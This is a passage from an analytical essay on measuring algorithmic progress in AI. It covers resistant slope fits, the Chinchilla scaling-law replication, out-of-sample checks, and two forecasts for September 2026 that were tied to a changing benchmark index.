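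Resistance to extreme values can be a drawback. If progress in the invented example really slowed after a fast start, the Theil–Sen estimate barely reflects the fast period. A large gap between the Theil–Sen and least-squares estimates is therefore a reason to check the end points.

None of these methods can repair an efficiency frontier that an error has changed. Suppose the database lists a tenth of the true compute for the middle invented model, so its log compute is 23.5 instead of 24.5. The two later models then no longer set records, so they drop off the frontier. Least squares, least absolute deviations and Theil–Sen all give a slope of 4.20 for the remaining three, or about 16,000× a year. Because the frontier now excludes the models that could have corrected the slope, resistant fits are more useful for lines fitted to all models than for lines fitted to the frontier.

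### Ties between different slopes

Least absolute deviations gives a range in the first column because every slope from 1.00 to 1.20 fits the original five models equally well. A program would normally report one of these slopes, and which one could depend on the software.

This problem also affects more complicated fits. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied scaling laws, equations that predict a model's loss (prediction error) from the resources used to train it. In an example with synthetic data, they found two curves within 1% of the best possible fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the range of the training data, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

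They then fitted four published sets of training runs with the standard method, which starts an optimiser from many points and keeps the best result. For each set, they searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these curves by factors of 14 to 146. Poor optimisation caused some of this variation, since the standard method's fitting loss was 2% to 180% above the true minimum. But the synthetic example shows that better optimisation won't always remove the ambiguity.

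Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all near-optimal fits. For a short threshold line, an analyst can do something similar by plotting the total loss against the slope. If the curve is nearly flat around the minimum, the reported slope is partly arbitrary.

### Outliers in the Chinchilla scaling law

A well-known scaling law shows how both outliers and software settings can affect a resistant fit. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance between model size and training data. They used the results to train a model called Chinchilla. One of their three methods fitted the equation

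L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. They fitted it with a Huber loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate this fit. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from a chart, using each point's position for model size and compute and its colour for loss. Five runs stood out. They had the fewest training tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of their main fit but also published the results with them included. (Standard errors are in brackets.)

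| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Replication without the five runs | Replication with the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |

The five runs are only 2% of the data, but including them raises β by almost a quarter and makes the estimate much less certain. The Huber loss didn't prevent this, even though its small cutoff (0.001) makes it behave almost like least absolute deviations. The runs had unusually little data for their size as well as unusually high losses, so they had high leverage on the part of the equation that describes the effect of data, but they hardly changed α.

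Besiroglu and colleagues say that including the five runs doesn't change their main conclusions. This holds for their criticism of the original fit, but the effect on the recommended balance between parameters and data is less clear. They report that the best model size grows with compute to the power of 0.51 both with and without the five runs. This power equals β/(α + β), but their published exponents with the five runs give 0.57. Combined with the other published values, these exponents give about 6 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the paper reports 25.6. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

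The original fit was wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber loss over the training runs instead of adding it up. The same parameters minimise both, but averaging changed the scale of the loss, which made their optimiser stop before it reached the minimum. One of the lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out.

The resulting equation recommended about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla itself used 20, and the other two methods and the replication's main fit support about the same ratio. The optimiser also stopped early during the bootstrap, so the refitted parameters hardly moved from their starting values. This produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the power that relates model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

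Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper caused a further error, which changes the predicted effect of data by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

These mistakes didn't overturn the practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the original results responded to several kinds of changes and found that the advice held. But an estimate of algorithmic progress that divides by β would be more sensitive. If the yearly gain in the numerator stayed the same, raising β from 0.366 to 0.452 would lower the estimate from 3× to 2.4× a year.

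An analyst who uses a resistant fit should therefore run it from several starting points, check that summing the loss and averaging it give the same answer, and keep enough digits in the exponents.

### When a mean is the right target

A median is useful when most slopes estimate the same rate and a few are wrong. If the true rate differs between capability levels, the extreme slopes contain information about that difference, which the median can discard.

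Suppose the true log slope is 0.5 at six low thresholds and 2.0 at five high ones. The median is 0.5, or 3× a year, and would stay the same even if progress at the high thresholds became ten times faster. The mean is 1.18, or 15× a year, which correctly describes the average rate, in log terms, at which the compute requirement falls across the eleven thresholds.

Such differences are plausible if efficiency gains grow with scale, as the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest. Scher also calculated slopes at every point on the index. Rates seemed faster at higher levels, although some lower levels also had fast rates.

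However, real differences should usually change gradually from one threshold to the next. Scher's slopes at 40, 45 and 50 are 1.22, 4.48 and 0.32, which correspond to 17×, 30,000× and 2× a year. The rate of algorithmic progress almost certainly doesn't rise and fall that sharply over ten points. The short duration and inefficient first model of the line for 45 explain its slope much better, so a mean that includes that slope is hard to defend.

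Scher's analysis of price per token gives a better case for using the mean. Its slopes rise from 0.53 at a threshold of 5 to 2.99 at 40, then fall to 0.95 at 65. The slopes at the five thresholds from 30 to 50 are all above 2.3, and no other slope is above 1.9. The mean is 1.83, or 68× a year, and the median is 1.57, or 37×. Removing the steepest line lowers the mean only to 1.73, or 54×, so no single line is responsible for the difference between the mean and the median.

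The pattern still doesn't prove that prices fell faster at those levels. The lines for 30, 35 and 40 all start on 12 September 2024, so they may share a first model with an unusually high price. Removing that model from all three lines at once would test whether the pattern depends on it.

Even when a mean is justified, it describes only the levels it includes. In the invented example, adding more high thresholds would raise the mean even if the underlying rates stayed the same. The analyst should therefore choose levels and weights that suit the question. A regulator concerned with one dangerous capability needs the rate near the level where that capability appears, and an average over the whole index could be far too high or too low.

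## Checking the rate against later models

Removing models, resampling them and averaging slopes differently all reuse the same data. An estimated rate can pass these tests and still be wrong for the following year, either because the models share an error or because progress speeds up or slows down. To check for this, the analyst has to predict the compute of models that aren't in the data yet and compare the predictions with the compute of the models developers later release.

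When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used cross-validation to compare specifications for their 2024 estimate, they held out AI models from the same years as those used for fitting, so the cross-validation didn't test the rate against later models.

### How to run the test

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date and keep only the models released by then.
2. Build the efficiency frontier for a capability threshold and fit its log slope, s.
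3. Predict the least compute that any model reaching the threshold will have used by a later date.
4. When that date comes, find the actual lowest figure.
5. Move the cutoff forward by a fixed interval, such as three months, and repeat.

The prediction in step 3 is

log₁₀ F(t) = log₁₀ F(t₀) − s · (t − t₀)

where F(t₀) is the lowest compute at the cutoff and t − t₀ is the number of years since then. The error is the gap between the actual and predicted log compute. Dividing it by the number of years gives the error in the log slope.

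The analyst should make the same predictions with a rate of 1× (no new record) and with the older estimate of 3×. If the fitted slope doesn't predict more accurately than both rates over several cutoffs, it has no demonstrated value for forecasting.

Anyone with a few years of data can run this test retrospectively. Scher's line for a threshold of 10 gives a crude example. Its last record dates from April 2024, and its slope of 1.85 implies a further 1,100-fold fall in compute by December 2025, when his data end. No later model beat the record, so the forecast would have been wrong by three orders of magnitude.

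This example is somewhat unfair, because a cutoff placed right after the last record guarantees that no new record follows. Using fixed calendar dates as cutoffs avoids the problem. The analyst should also use the scores and compute estimates that were available at each cutoff, since later corrections can make an old forecast look better than it was.

### Zhang and colleagues' test on later releases

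Zhang and colleagues tested their quantile curves this way. The curves predict the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute don't exceed. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted curves to the models in each of the first three periods and tested them on the models in the next.

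The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the intended 98% and the actual share of models at or below the curve, averaged over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods.

| Type of curve | Period used for fitting | Next period |
|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 |
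| Simple S-shaped curve | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Separate constants fitted the original data best but did worse on later models than either rising curve. An analyst who looked only at the first column would therefore have chosen the constants. Zhang and colleagues also tuned two settings of the S-shaped curve on random halves of each period. This barely changed the errors in the next period, which suggests that the main difficulty was change over time.

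On four of the six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve's error stayed within 2 percentage points for every pair of periods. But only 2% of models should be above the curve, so an error of 2 points could mean that twice as many newer models beat it as intended. On the hardest MATH problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models beat the curve fitted to the earliest period.

If the curve is stable, so that later models need as much compute as earlier ones to reach the same score, algorithmic progress on that benchmark is close to 1× a year, or almost none. But this test could easily miss faster progress. Over three months, a rate of 16× a year only halves the compute needed, and a rate of 3× a year reduces it by about a quarter.

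Many of the later models also share base models with the earlier ones. Every period includes more than a hundred models built on Llama-3-8B. Comparing models that share a base can show improvements in post-training, but not in the efficiency of pre-training.

Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The leaderboard curves remained above the best new scores on most benchmarks, with the main exceptions again in mathematics. This test covers a longer period and includes new base models, but it is easier to pass, because a curve that is much too high also stays above every score. Mathematics scores improved mostly among high-compute models, so a single yearly factor would describe the improvement poorly.

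A benchmark can also look stable because models have run out of room to improve. On an older version of the leaderboard, scores on several benchmarks rose sharply between the first two periods, and all the benchmarks were saturated by the third.

### A check with two Qwen models

Scher checked his 57× rate against Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two Alibaba models whose running costs he also compared. At 57× a year, training compute should take 7.1 months to fall from the first model's 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the second's 7.8 × 10²³. The actual gap was about 7.5 months, so Scher considers that the rate passed the check.

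The same fall would take 10.4 months at 16× a year and 26 months at 3×. On its own, the pair implies a rate of about 47× a year, or 15× if the true fall in compute were half as large. It therefore supports the view that catch-up can be much faster than 3× a year, but it can't distinguish between Scher's two headline rates.

It is also a much weaker check than a forecast. Scher picked the pair by hand, partly because both models were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out, and such a pair is likely to show rapid progress. Both models also fall within the period he used to fit the rate. A better check would select pairs by a rule set in advance, such as comparing every developer's successive generations, and include only models released after the fit.

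### Two forecasts for September 2026

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published on 24 December 2025, includes a forecast that could be checked against later releases. It starts from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which has a listed score of 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the lowest training compute of any model scoring 65 would be 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP as a central estimate, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴.

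Scher also offered to bet on his views. Shah replied that the stakes would have to reach six or seven figures to be worth his time, and instead forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. He assumed Scher's data was correct and expected DeepSeek's models to be more efficient than most, which would make the starting point harder to improve on.

The forecasts cover exactly one year from the model's release, so each outcome converts directly into a yearly rate.

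| Yearly rate | Least compute (FLOP) | In Scher's interval? | In Shah's interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no new record) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 3× (older estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| 13× (Shah's forecast) | 3 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| 16× (Scher's median) | 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| 20× (Scher's forecast) | 1.9 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| 57× (Scher's weighted mean) | 6.7 × 10²² | Yes | Yes |

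Scher's interval contains the predictions of all three published rates, so a result inside it would not show which rate was right. Outcomes between 1.9 × 10²² and 6 × 10²² FLOP, or between 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall in his interval but outside Shah's. If both intervals contain the outcome, Shah's forecast usually deserves more credit because it is narrower. If both forecasts are roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, outcomes between about 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would favour Shah.

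Errors in compute estimates make the comparison harder. The one-year predictions from 3× and 16× differ by a factor of 5.4, and those from 16× and 57× by a factor of 3.5. Epoch AI's "Likely" grade allows for an error of up to a factor of 10, more than either gap. Its "Confident" grade allows for a factor of 3, which would only just separate the predictions. A two-year forecast would work better because the gaps would grow to factors of 29 and 13.

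The two central forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6. This surprised Scher, who had thought Shah expected slower progress. Shah explained that he does expect slower catch-up than his forecast implies, because he thinks this kind of target tends to overestimate the speed of catch-up.

### How the index changed

The deadline has passed, but neither Scher nor Shah seems to have published a resolution. The forecasts can't be settled as written, partly because the index no longer measures the same thing.

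Scher used version 3.0, which Artificial Analysis replaced in January 2026. VentureBeat reported that the leading models had scored up to 73 on version 3.0 but scored about 50 or less on version 4.0. In August 2026, the top model on version 4.1.1 scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Applied to version 4.1.1 scores, a threshold of 65 would have excluded every model at that time, including models far more capable than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

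Scores can also fall sharply between later versions. Artificial Analysis gives Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B a score of 32 on version 4.1.1 in *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*, but 18 on a later version in *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*. It gives Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro 26 in the second comparison, down from 54 on version 4.0 in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The models didn't get worse, but anyone who combined scores from different versions would conclude that the compute needed to reach a given score had risen.

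No simple conversion can fix this, because the tests changed. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* implies that only three of the ten benchmarks from version 3.0 were still in the index at the deadline. These were Humanity's Last Exam, the programming test SciCode and a test of reasoning over long documents, which together made up 25% of the score. Version 5.0 dropped all three in October 2026.

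One possible fix is to use DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on a newer version as the threshold. But the newer versions give more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Developers have trained recent models for such tasks much more than older ones, so progress would probably look faster. Other changes could make it look slower. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test material to 40% in version 4.2, to make it harder for developers to train models specifically for the index.

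A better fix would be to run the ten original benchmarks on the new candidates. Artificial Analysis no longer reports several of them, including MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, so someone else would have to run those, which is feasible for open-weight models.

### Doubts about the starting model

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp may never have scored 65.9. According to Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek released another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 1 December 2025, and that model reportedly scored 66 on version 3.0. Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, a page on a website that republishes index scores, listed V3.2-Exp at 32.9 in April 2026. That would be less than half its listed score on version 3.0, while the leading models' scores fell by only about a third. Scher's data may therefore have combined V3.2's score with V3.2-Exp's date and compute, though the evidence for this is thin.

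If so, the forecast would cover ten months of progress instead of twelve. With the same starting compute, a rate of 57× a year would give 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the figure in the table. Scher's line for a threshold of 60 would also lose its last model, but that line has no weight in his weighted mean.

### Small models released before the deadline

Several small models are plausible candidates for the record, but none has a compute estimate reliable enough to settle the forecasts. One is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which is almost certainly more capable than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) points out that the model came within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters.

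However, a small model can take a lot of compute to train. By Epoch AI's rule of six operations per parameter per token, a 27-billion-parameter model would exceed Scher's central forecast after 1.2 trillion tokens of training. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion. If Qwen 3.8 27B was trained on as many, it used 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a quarter less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and above both forecasters' intervals.

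Models that use only a small part of their network for each token are stronger candidates, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is another way to compare them. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists a score of 144 for that model. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists the same score for an Alibaba model from February 2026 whose name suggests it has about 3 billion active parameters.

If Qwen 3.5 Flash used as much training compute as Scher estimated for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a similar model from the previous generation, the record would have fallen by a factor of about 4.9. If it was trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 was, the factor would be about 12. A rate of 3× implies 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have required training the model on about 70 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Qwen2.5.

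On this index, catch-up was probably faster than 3× over the year. The figures don't set an upper limit on the rate, because a model with less compute may have reached the same score before the deadline. They are also rough, since the scores are rounded, the token counts are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the compute used for post-training and for any larger model that Qwen 3.5 Flash learned from.

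### Writing a forecast that others can settle

Shah's forecast assumed that the index would "behave reasonably regularly and predictably over the next year". A forecaster can avoid relying on this assumption by naming a model to match and a fixed set of benchmarks, and by saving the scores and test settings. The forecaster should also specify the source of the compute estimates, the lowest acceptable grade for them, and a deadline for late estimates.

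The check should also include a rule for leading candidates that have no compute estimate. Leaving them out could make the lowest-compute record look higher than it is. One option is to report a range from the lowest plausible compute of an undocumented candidate to the lowest documented compute. If that range includes the predictions of both the 3× and 57× rates, the forecast remains unsettled, however many models have reached the threshold.
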